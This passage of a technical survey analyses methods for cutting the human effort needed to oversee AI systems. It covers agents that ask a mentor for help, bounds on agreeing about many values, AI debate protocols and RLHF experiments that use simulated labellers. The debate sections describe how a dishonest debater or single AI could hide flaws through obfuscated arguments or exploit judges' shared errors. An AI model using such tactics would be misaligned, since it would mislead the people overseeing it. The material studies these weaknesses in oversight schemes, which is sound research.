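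The main assumption is that the agent's list of policies, which can be infinite, includes the person's true policy. The agent's initial probability for that policy also has to be well above $\alpha$. The environment can be almost anything. Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubed calling probabilities over all time is finite. The agent may keep calling forever, but less and less often. The number of calls over $T$ steps is at most proportional to $T^{2/3}$, so when a run is a thousand times longer, the limit on calls per step is ten times lower.

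They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each client has four requirements, such as a Michelin star, and the agent has to learn whether each one applies a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. This gives about half a million possible policies. A client who sees strong evidence of the wrong pattern quits. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the travel agent about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. Roughly 12,300 of the steps required a recommendation, so the imitator queried on about 4% of them. Counting alone would allow as few as five queries, because the half-million policies amount to 19 bits and each query reveals four yes-or-no choices. The additional queries are due to noise and the imitator's caution.

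The theorem is much weaker than this result. For the restaurant problem, with all policies equally likely at the start, the bound falls below one call per step only after about $2\times10^{50}$ steps. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that is extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world reacts the same way to both. But their bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the person, so making a disaster a thousand times rarer under the person barely lowers the bound.

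Pre-training should help, because it can raise the true policy's starting probability. If that probability doubles and the developer doubles $\alpha$ to match, the limit on the total of the cubed calling probabilities falls about sixteenfold. The limit on the number of calls in a run of a given length grows only with the cube root of that total, so it falls about 2.5-fold. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the agent watch the person for a while first. If half of the candidate policies confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the probability of the true one. But if the wrong candidates differ from the person only in rare situations, watching does little to rule them out, and the danger is likely to lie in those situations. A language model also has no explicit list of policies, so nobody can read off the probability it gives to the true one or check that the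 probability isn't zero.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list of probabilities with a measure of similarity. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances close to what its human mentor would achieve. The agent never observes the chances, only what the mentor does when asked for help. Learning is possible because of an assumption called "local generalization", which says that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two.

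This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of calls falls to zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides situations into many small sections, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from a call about one. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 calls, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. If each wrong action has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of getting through a million steps without one, whereas the mentor would be certain to do so.

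Limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be avoids this problem. One suitable limit is to require that the class of possible policies have finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of two actions. Under this limit, the situations must be fairly spread out, so that an adversary can't pick exact points. A stricter limit, finite Littlestone dimension, works even against an adversary who can. The agent needs to know the class but not the mentor's policy. It replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies, at most $(41/\epsilon)^d$ of them for VC dimension $d$, the same kind of list as in the counting bound.

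The agent usually follows a policy drawn from the list, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor. It calls the mentor at random now and then to update the policies' weights, which keeps mistakes infrequent. It also calls whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take, which limits the harm from each mistake.

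If $n$ numbers describe a situation and the run lasts $T$ steps, calls occur on at most about $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ of the steps. The agent's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Steps with a call, run of a million | Steps with a call, run of a billion | Added chance of catastrophe, run of a million | Added chance of catastrophe, run of a billion |
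|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% | 52% | 37% |

Both columns of risk fall as the run gets longer, even though they show totals, not averages. But if the agent's input consisted of ten numbers, the share of steps on which it calls the mentor would not fall to 10% until the run lasted $10^{42}$ steps. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without trying dangerous actions, but an agent whose input has more than a few dimensions would still call the mentor often in any run of practical length.

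In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states where some actions can't be undone. The average loss per step relative to the mentor still goes to zero, and so does how often the agent asks for help, but the bound still gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

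The theorem in the 2025 paper is for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues leave the case of an agent with an initial dataset to later work. Pre-training could plausibly reduce the number of calls by supplying examples of safe behaviour in many situations and by describing situations with fewer numbers. But it could also place situations that require opposite actions close together. A language model may represent a request to delete a temporary folder and a request to delete the only backup very similarly. Local generalization would then fail, and nothing would prompt the agent to call.

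### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper on safety-critical cases, treats alignment as a conversation. There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, which for a chatbot might include honesty and privacy. Each objective scores the possible states of a task between 0 and 1, and each agent has its own information and beliefs about the state. The agents exchange messages, for example ratings or preferences, until the scores that any two of them expect differ by at most $\epsilon$, with high probability. Nayebi's general lower bound on the conversation is proportional to

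$$M N^2\log(1/\epsilon)\text{ bits}$$

The proof is another counting argument. Each agent holds a private number, and the score depends on their sum. If one agent sends another only $t$ bits, there are at most $2^t$ possible messages, and each can bring the two agents' expectations within $\epsilon$ of each other for only a small share of the possible numbers. For $\epsilon=0.01$, two agents need about five bits. Nayebi then multiplies this bound by the number of pairs of agents and the number of objectives.

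Multiplying by the number of objectives is sound in this example because the objectives have nothing in common, but multiplying by the number of pairs is doubtful because several agents can use the same message. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which at five bits each makes 225 bits per objective. But if every agent rounds its number to one of 50 levels and announces it to the whole group, each announcement takes six bits and all ten agents agree after 60 bits. The number of bits in this example therefore grows roughly in proportion to $N$, and the factor $N^2$ needs a different proof.

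The 2026 version adds a stronger bound, proportional to

$$MN^2\,[D\nu+\log(1/\epsilon)]$$

where $D$ is the number of states in the smallest task and $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. It applies only to conversations in which each bit shifts the evidence by a limited factor and the agents first settle on common initial beliefs by a particular method. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states, so with $\nu=0.1$ the term $D\nu$ is about 100 million. Pre-training matters a great deal here. Nayebi suggests that models trained mostly on human data may start with beliefs close to people's, at least on average. If $\nu$ were one in a million, $D\nu$ would be about 1,000.

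The general bound holds even for agents with similar beliefs, because the agents in the proof start with the same beliefs but don't know each other's private numbers. Pre-training reduces the communication needed to learn this kind of private information only if it lets the model predict what a particular person would say.

Nayebi also gives an upper bound for agents with limited computing power, weighting calls to people and to AI systems separately. For one person and one AI system, with very loose tolerances and a task that has only one possible state, the bound on the number of calls is 26 billion digits long, even though a single state leaves nothing to be uncertain about. The bound is a guarantee for one protocol, designed to look statistically like a conversation between perfect reasoners, and not a prediction of how many calls such a task would need.

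Nayebi concludes from the lower bounds that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small list. The arithmetic supports this only if the number of separate values is astronomically large. With one person, one AI system and 1,000 unrelated objectives, the general bound is about 5,000 yes-or-no answers, or $10,000 at $2 each. If each of a billion situations needed its own objective, it would be 5 billion answers and $10 billion. So by this bound, a long list of values is affordable if each value applies across many situations. Noise is a bigger obstacle. Measuring 1,000 weights to within 0.01 at 40,000 comparisons each would take 40 million comparisons and cost $80 million.

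## Theory: checking a long computation with few human judgements

The bounds so far count the judgements people have to make, but not the time each one takes. For a long output, a single judgement can take days. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model drafting a legal contract. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so a lawyer would have to read the whole document carefully to produce one training label.

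Another example from the paper is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The reviewer has to search for studies, exclude any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. If the search finds 1,000 studies, the screening alone takes 1,000 expert judgements. At the illustrative $100 each, checking the review costs $100,000.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a cheaper way to check such work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They narrow their disagreement down to one small point, and a human judge decides only that point. This can work because a false conclusion has to rest on a false step somewhere, and the opponent has a reason to find it. (Nayebi's bounds, by contrast, count the messages needed before people and AI systems agree.)

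### Cross-examination

In the simplest version, with debaters called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation. Where a step requires human judgement, she writes the answer she expects a person to give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose Alice concludes that caffeine helps, but only because she excluded study 417, which was sound. Her transcript must then contain a false entry saying that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. Bob does the same screening and points out the false entry, and the judge reads only study 417. If Alice has made no mistakes, the judge will confirm any step Bob names. Checking the review now takes one call and costs $100.

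The judge doesn't need to trace an error back to its source. If Alice miscounts the studies at one step and then uses the wrong count correctly at the next, only the first step is faulty, and Bob has to name that one.

Cross-examination is a more general rule that lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Without it, the debaters can still find the faulty step by halving. Alice describes the state of the computation at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. A computation of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds, just as the threshold example took ten questions, but here the debaters do the searching and the human oracle answers at most one question. However, the judge has to read a full description of the computation's state in every round.

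Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check a computation of $T$ steps, regardless of $T$, even if any step may itself be a human judgement. The honest debater needs about $T\log T$ steps of computing, or about 20 million for a million-step computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 proposal had assumed that both debaters could compute without limit, so an honest debater might have needed far more computing power than any real system has. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with little computation.

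The theorem also covers tasks that come without instructions. Alice first proposes a plan and argues for it, and her transcript then includes the steps of checking that argument.

The debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately, and the theory assumes they can do so exactly, without using any human time. If Alice predicted each of the 1,000 screening judgements with 99% accuracy, she would make about ten mistakes. Bob could win by pointing out any one of them, even if her conclusion was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

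Alice must also be able to write out the whole computation in steps that people can judge. This is a reasonable requirement for a literature review, but less so for a model that reaches its answers by shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, because the version that people could check might be too long to write out.

### When people's answers vary

In the basic protocol, each question has one correct human answer, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which people disagree. Alice states a probability for each judgement, for example a 75% chance that a reviewer would find a clear flaw in a given study. A random draw then sets the entry to yes with that probability, and to no otherwise. Each debater supplies a random number for the draw, so neither can control the result alone. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question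 to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the probability she stated.

The number of people the judge has to ask depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. The theorem measures this with a constant $K$:

$$\text{change in the chance of a "yes" conclusion} \;<\; K\times\text{largest change in the chance of a "yes" to any question}$$

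The number of human calls grows as $K^2$, and again $T$ doesn't appear. But $K$ can grow with the length of the computation. Suppose the conclusion is "yes" only if all 1,000 answers are "yes". If each answer is certain to be "yes", so is the conclusion. If each is "yes" with probability 99.9%, the chance of a "yes" conclusion falls to 37%. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each answer's probability changes the conclusion's probability by 63 points, so $K$ is at least 632 and $K^2$ is about 400,000. Asking all 1,000 questions would take fewer human calls.

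A majority vote is much less sensitive. If each of 1,000 answers has a two-thirds chance of being "yes", $K$ is only about 5 and $K^2$ about 25.

These figures leave out a huge constant. With $K=1$, the judge must collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question for a verdict that is right with probability at least 60%. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability. The proof's constants are loose, and a practical version could tolerate larger errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a stated probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 answers. That is still about 740 times as many calls as the basic protocol needs, and it saves only about a quarter of this review's 1,000 judgements.

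### Debate Query Complexity

Fixing the number of human calls doesn't determine how much of the transcript the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this with Debate Query Complexity (DQC). For a function with a yes-or-no answer, DQC is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, for the honest debater to always be able to win. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read, and the length of the transcript doesn't count toward DQC.

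Cross-examination gives an upper bound. Suppose a circuit computes the function. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the circuit has $2^{20}$ gates, or about a million, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. With $2^{20}$ gates, this number takes 20 bits.
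3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which are three more bits.

The judge reads at most 23 bits. In general,

$$\text{DQC}\le\log_2(\text{number of gates})+3$$

For shallow circuits, another bound on the number of bits the judge reads is the circuit's depth plus one, or eleven bits for a circuit ten gates deep. The debaters start at the final output and take turns choosing one input of the current gate until they reach a single bit of the original input.

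DQC is also at least $\log_2 n$ for any function that depends on all $n$ of its input bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. These positions must include every input bit, because otherwise changing a missing bit could change the correct answer without changing the verdict. If the judge may choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time, this lower bound falls by only three bits.

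For some functions, the two bounds are close. Whether a string of $2^{20}$ bits contains an odd number of ones depends on every bit, so the judge must read at least 20 bits. A circuit with $2^{20}-1$ gates can compute the answer, so 23 bits are enough.

The paper's main theorem is that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions whose DQC grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, even if the time needed grows exponentially. An example is working out who will win a long board game by trying every line of play, because the computer needs to remember only the line it is currently trying. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer also gets extra information of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of a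 given length.

The proof in one direction uses cross-examination twice. The 2018 work on debate showed that a judge with a polynomial amount of computing time can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a debate. Alice now also writes out that judge's computation, and Bob names one faulty step in it. For an input of $n = 2^{20}$ bits, a judge's circuit with $n^3$ gates has $2^{60}$ gates, and the new judge reads at most 63 bits. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can reach only a polynomial number of positions, so the debate can be short, and a table of all the judge's moves is small enough to serve as the extra information.

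DQC counts bits, not minutes of human thought, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the human effort needed to check an answer grows with $\log n$ and not with the difficulty of the task. In the 23-bit example, 20 bits give the number of a gate, which software could look up. The other three are for checking a single logic gate, which software could also do. A judge might take an hour to decide whether a contract clause is enforceable, even though the answer is a single bit.

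The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, no known method would let an honest debater find the right answer in a feasible time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic computing power as an open problem. They also leave open how the count changes when some steps require human value judgements, which cost the most.

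### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When a full transcript would be too long, the debaters can try to explore only part of it. Alice divides her claim into a few smaller claims, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, and they repeat this with the claim he picked until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. But Bob may know that one of the smaller claims is false without being able to tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

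Prime numbers provide an example. Suppose $x$ is the product of two enormous secret primes. A fast test shows that $x$ isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $x$ into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob has to guess, and he has to guess again each time Alice divides the range he chose. If Alice makes $q$ smaller claims in each of $d$ rounds, Bob finds the flaw in about one of every $q^d$ debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments have also come up naturally in earlier experiments.

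In the 2025 paper, Alice, now the "prover", still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the "estimator", only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges only in the last round. Alice earns reward when Bob's estimates are inconsistent from one round to the next, or with the person's answer, in the direction she named. The possible reward grows each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses.

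In the example with primes, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives the original claim a probability near zero and each of the 100 smaller claims 99%. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one of the smaller claims to be false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong.

This makes an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can cast doubt on a good argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each smaller claim changes its truth value with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number. An argument that needs all $q$ of its parts to be true has $\rho=q$. If the conclusion instead follows the majority of nine pieces of evidence, six of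 which support it, at least two of the six must change to reverse it, so $\rho=6/2=3$.

Alice and Bob get a useful training signal after about $\rho^d$ debates, compared with $q^d$ when Bob guesses. With five rounds ($d=5$), nine pieces of evidence per round ($q=9$), and $\rho=3$ throughout, they need 243 debates instead of 59,049. Each debate uses one human call, so at $2 per call the cost falls from about $118,000 to $486, ignoring constant factors.

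Alice doesn't gain from using an unstable argument, because Bob can still win against false ones. But she will also lose with a true claim if the only argument she can find for it is unstable, as a long mathematical proof might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to software that checks proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But many arguments mix the two. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the British government's AI Security Institute expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may first have to interpret the question, and if the interpretation is wrong, later evidence won't help.

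The guarantee about Bob is also weaker than it may sound. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only a limited amount of computing beyond Alice's, but the method it uses to construct him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The limit on his computing also contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, which is about 1.2 billion when $q=9$. And the result is an average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on any particular one. (The first version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

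### Errors that people share

A more serious objection is that people make systematic mistakes, which UK AISI describes as strongly correlated between judges and over time. Debate can make this worse, because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. Suppose people wrongly accept an invalid statistical adjustment that appears in 1% of steps. A check of one random step would encounter it 1% of the time. A dishonest Alice can base her whole argument on that adjustment, and the judge will rule against Bob when he correctly identifies the invalid step. A dishonest Bob can likewise attack sound steps that people tend to wrongly reject.

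Training would then reward the debaters for finding more mistakes like this one. Prover–estimator debate has the same weakness. Its last round compares Bob's estimate with the person's answer, so Bob does best by predicting the person's mistake. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether debate can work when the human oracle is wrong about some questions. UK AISI also lists as unsolved whether the estimator could block questions that exploit a known bias.

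### One AI system instead of two

Debate also needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) studies what a judge can do with only one system, which may be dishonest. No such method works for every computation, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

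Their first method therefore assumes that the result stays the same when up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the human answers are wrong. It has three main steps:

1. The AI system writes down every question and the answer it expects from a person. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the computation reaches the claimed result with those answers.
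3. The judge picks entries at random, puts the questions to a person, and accepts the result only if every answer matches.

By the same rule as for rare failures, about $3/\epsilon$ random checks without a mismatch give 95% confidence that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the entries are wrong. With $\epsilon=1\%$, this takes about 300 calls to the judge, whether the computation uses 10,000 human judgements or 10 million. If one wrong answer among 10,000 could change the result, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.01%. That would take more than 30,000 calls, while checking every answer would take only 10,000.

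Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes. A developer could add robustness by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote, as long as people's errors are independent. Even an honest system that predicts each human answer with 99% accuracy would match all 300 checks only about 5% of the time, so the judge would usually reject a correct result. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches and use more checks.

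Their second method needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so one check at a random point almost always exposes a false list of answers. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, because a standard technique can convert a database into such a polynomial. It is hard to see how a person could be such an oracle, because a random point usually doesn't correspond to a question a person could understand.

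### From checking one answer to training

These counts are for checking a single answer. Training on $M$ debates with $q$ human calls each takes $Mq$ calls if people answer all of them. InstructGPT's training used about 300,000 episodes. If each episode were instead a task with 1,000 human judgements, the bill at $2 per call would be:

| How people check each answer | Calls per answer | Total calls | Cost |
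|---|---|---|---|
| Every judgement | 1,000 | 300 million | $600 million |
| Cross-examination, people always agree | 1 | 300,000 | $600,000 |
| Cross-examination, checking a probability to within five points | 740 | 222 million | $444 million |
| Single AI system, result tolerates 1% wrong answers | 300 | 90 million | $180 million |

Only cross-examination with consistent answers needs as few human judgements as ordinary labelling. The count in the third row is based on Bob disputing a step in every debate, so it would be lower if he often had nothing to dispute. Prover–estimator debate also uses one human judgement per debate, but the debaters learn very little from many of those debates.

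After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debates without people and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. During training, a learned judge could replace most of the human judgements, but this would reward the debaters for finding questions that the judge gets wrong.

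## Experiments with simulated labellers

Researchers already use learned judges in place of people when they measure how many labels a training method needs. A fair comparison takes at least one complete run of each method, and each run needs fresh labels because the methods show the labeller different outputs, so using people soon becomes too expensive. Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, compared four algorithms on 200,000 training prompts. One human label per prompt for each algorithm would cost $1.6 million at the illustrative $2 per label. The team also developed each algorithm by trial and error, which takes many more runs.

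A simulated labeller costs almost nothing to query. For language models, it is usually a large reward model trained on human comparisons. It scores two responses and samples a preference between them from the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers can also compute the exact preference probability instead of estimating it from votes. The drawback is that the labeller has a fixed reward and independent noise, so the theory's assumptions about people hold by construction.

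The practice of simulating labellers comes from robot control, where a scripted teacher can compare two clips using the task's true reward. SURF, a 2022 method for simulated robots, got more training data from the same number of comparisons by treating the reward model's most confident predictions as extra labels and by cropping clips to make new examples. No formula gives the true reward for a chatbot's response, so the simulated labeller has to be a learned model, which makes errors too.

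### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained with RLHF. Their simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured performance by win rate, the average probability that the labeller prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

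The experiments compared offline RLHF, the periodic variant and two online algorithms that update the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. One, called online RLHF, queries a random pair from sixteen responses to each prompt. The other, information-directed exploration, queries the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under its reward model.

In online training, the win rate is known to climb for a while and then fall sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A lower learning rate delays the fall but also limits the improvement. Their solution, the "affirmative nudge", slightly changes the policy update. Normally, if the reward model gives one response a 75% chance of beating the other, training raises that response's probability and lowers the other's, both with a weight of 0.25. A nudge of 0.05, for example, increases the first weight to 0.30 and reduces the second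 to 0.20.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents tanking but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others that nobody has compared, including nonsense. The nudge makes the upward push larger than the downward one, which should keep the policy closer to responses it has produced.

Information-directed exploration also needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, which it gets from an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same labels but may predict different rewards. Training 100 separate nine-billion-parameter models would take far too much compute, so the members share one large network that turns each response into a list of numbers. Each member also has a small "head" that helps turn the list into a reward. The head contains two small networks, one with random weights that never change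 and one that is trained. If the labels cover a certain kind of response well, the trained networks compensate for the random ones and the members predict similar rewards. For unfamiliar responses, the random networks make the predictions differ. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. The algorithm queries the pair for which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. If half the heads give a response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero. For one prompt in the experiment, about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

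With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At $2 per label, that would cut the bill from $400,000 to less than $40,000. Only part of this saving comes from the choice of pairs, because online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF. The tenfold figure combines the effects of online updates, the nudge and the ensemble. Asghari and colleagues plot the curves separately but don't say how much the ensemble saves on its own.

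The online algorithms save labels partly by using more computation for each one. They generate 32 responses per label, while offline RLHF generates four, two for the query and two for training the policy. Since the best online algorithm needs only a tenth of the labels to match offline RLHF, the total numbers of responses are similar, at about 640,000 for the online algorithm and 800,000 for offline RLHF. These totals don't account for the computation used to train the heads.

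A bigger concern is that the same simulator supplies the labels and calculates the win rate. The new prompts can reveal whether the policy has exploited errors in its own reward model, but not errors in the simulator. If the simulator overrates confident answers, an efficient learner will pick up that bias sooner, which will raise its win rate. Asghari and colleagues argue that a labeller much larger than the learner makes choices complex enough to resemble people's. But that complexity makes the choices harder to imitate without necessarily making them more like people's. Outsiders also can't easily check the result, because the prompts are internal to Google and the team chose not to publish enough detail to reproduce it.

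### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels with their best algorithm would match one billion with offline RLHF. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the formula gives 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Each time the number of labels doubles, the share of comparisons the model loses is multiplied by $2^{-b}$. Setting the two algorithms' win rates equal gives

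$$n_{\text{offline}}=a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{online}}}{a_{\text{online}}}\right)^{k},\qquad k=\frac{b_{\text{online}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}$$

The equivalent offline count therefore grows as a power of the online count. The two quoted comparisons are enough to estimate the exponent. From 20,000 to one million is a 50-fold increase online, and from 200,000 to one billion is a 5,000-fold increase offline, so $k=\ln 5{,}000/\ln 50\approx 2.2$. The gain at one million labels is $10\times 50^{\,k-1}$, which depends heavily on $k$:

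| Exponent $k$ | Offline labels equivalent to one million online | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

The experiment does not test the exponent at these sizes. One billion labels is 5,000 times the largest offline run, and even one million is five times the number of training prompts.

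The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that all its win-rate curves levelled off and attributes this to the reward model's limited capacity. If the online curve levels off, the projected gain shrinks. If the offline curve levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels will match the online result, and the gain becomes infinite even when the two win rates are close.

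A thousandfold gain in labels can also correspond to a modest difference in quality. Suppose that $b$ is 0.1 for offline RLHF and that both models lose 30% of comparisons at the point where they match. With one million labels each, the formula gives win rates of about 74% offline and 87% online. That is a worthwhile improvement, but no developer would pay $2 billion for a billion labels to achieve it with offline RLHF. The thousandfold saving is also extrapolated from a curve far outside its data, whereas the tenfold saving was measured.

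### Smaller experiments on choosing what to ask

The 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues tests the choice of pairs more directly, because the language model itself never changes. For each prompt, Gemini Nano writes 100 candidate responses, the algorithm picks two for the simulated labeller to compare, and only the reward model learns. At the end, the reward model picks the best of 100 new candidates. The best method, double Thompson sampling, uses an ensemble of ten heads. It draws one head at random and takes that head's favourite response, then keeps drawing heads until one has a different favourite, and queries that pair. (If 30 draws all fail, it picks the second response at random.)

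This method needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. This is partly because the evaluation required the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, which means telling very good ones apart. Two random responses are both among the top ten less than 1% of the time, so random pairs rarely provide that comparison. Random pairs may also have done worse than they would in practice, because each learner kept only its latest 3,200 answers for further training, whereas a developer would normally keep them all.

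Querying the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the method kept refining its estimates of responses already known to be poor. Asghari and colleagues later succeeded with nearly the same rule. Their candidates came from a policy that improved throughout training, so fewer queries probably went to poor responses.

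The simulated labeller in the 2024 experiment agreed with about 75% of recorded human choices, which is comparable to the 70–80% rate at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another. But this figure can't show whether the simulated labeller's mistakes are random or systematic.

**ADPO.** Most of the smaller experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began. ADPO, the practical version of APPO from Ji and colleagues, uses this reward to decide when to query. If the rewards of the two responses differ by less than 1.5, meaning less than 82% confidence in the winner, ADPO requests the label. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

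Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on about 62,000 prompts, each with two recorded responses and a recorded preference, so a query only revealed an existing label. They call the labels human, but the dataset was used to train the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists among the models that learned from preferences generated with an AI judge.

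| Training | Labels | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels, best of three settings | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than DPO with about half the labels. However, DPO had almost reached its final score after little more than half the labels, so most of the reduction in labels was possible without selecting which examples to label. ADPO without pseudo-labels did no better than DPO, which suggests that the pseudo-labels produced the improvement. The improvement comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, DPO's average is 0.3 points higher than ADPO's. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and none of them directly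 measures whether people prefer the answers.

**ActiveDPO.** Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty more carefully in *ActiveDPO*, published at ICLR 2026. They keep APPO's formula for the uncertainty about a pair but replace the fixed features with gradients, which show how a response's reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. A full gradient has one number for every model parameter, so ActiveDPO computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compresses each gradient to a shorter list, for example of 8,192 numbers.

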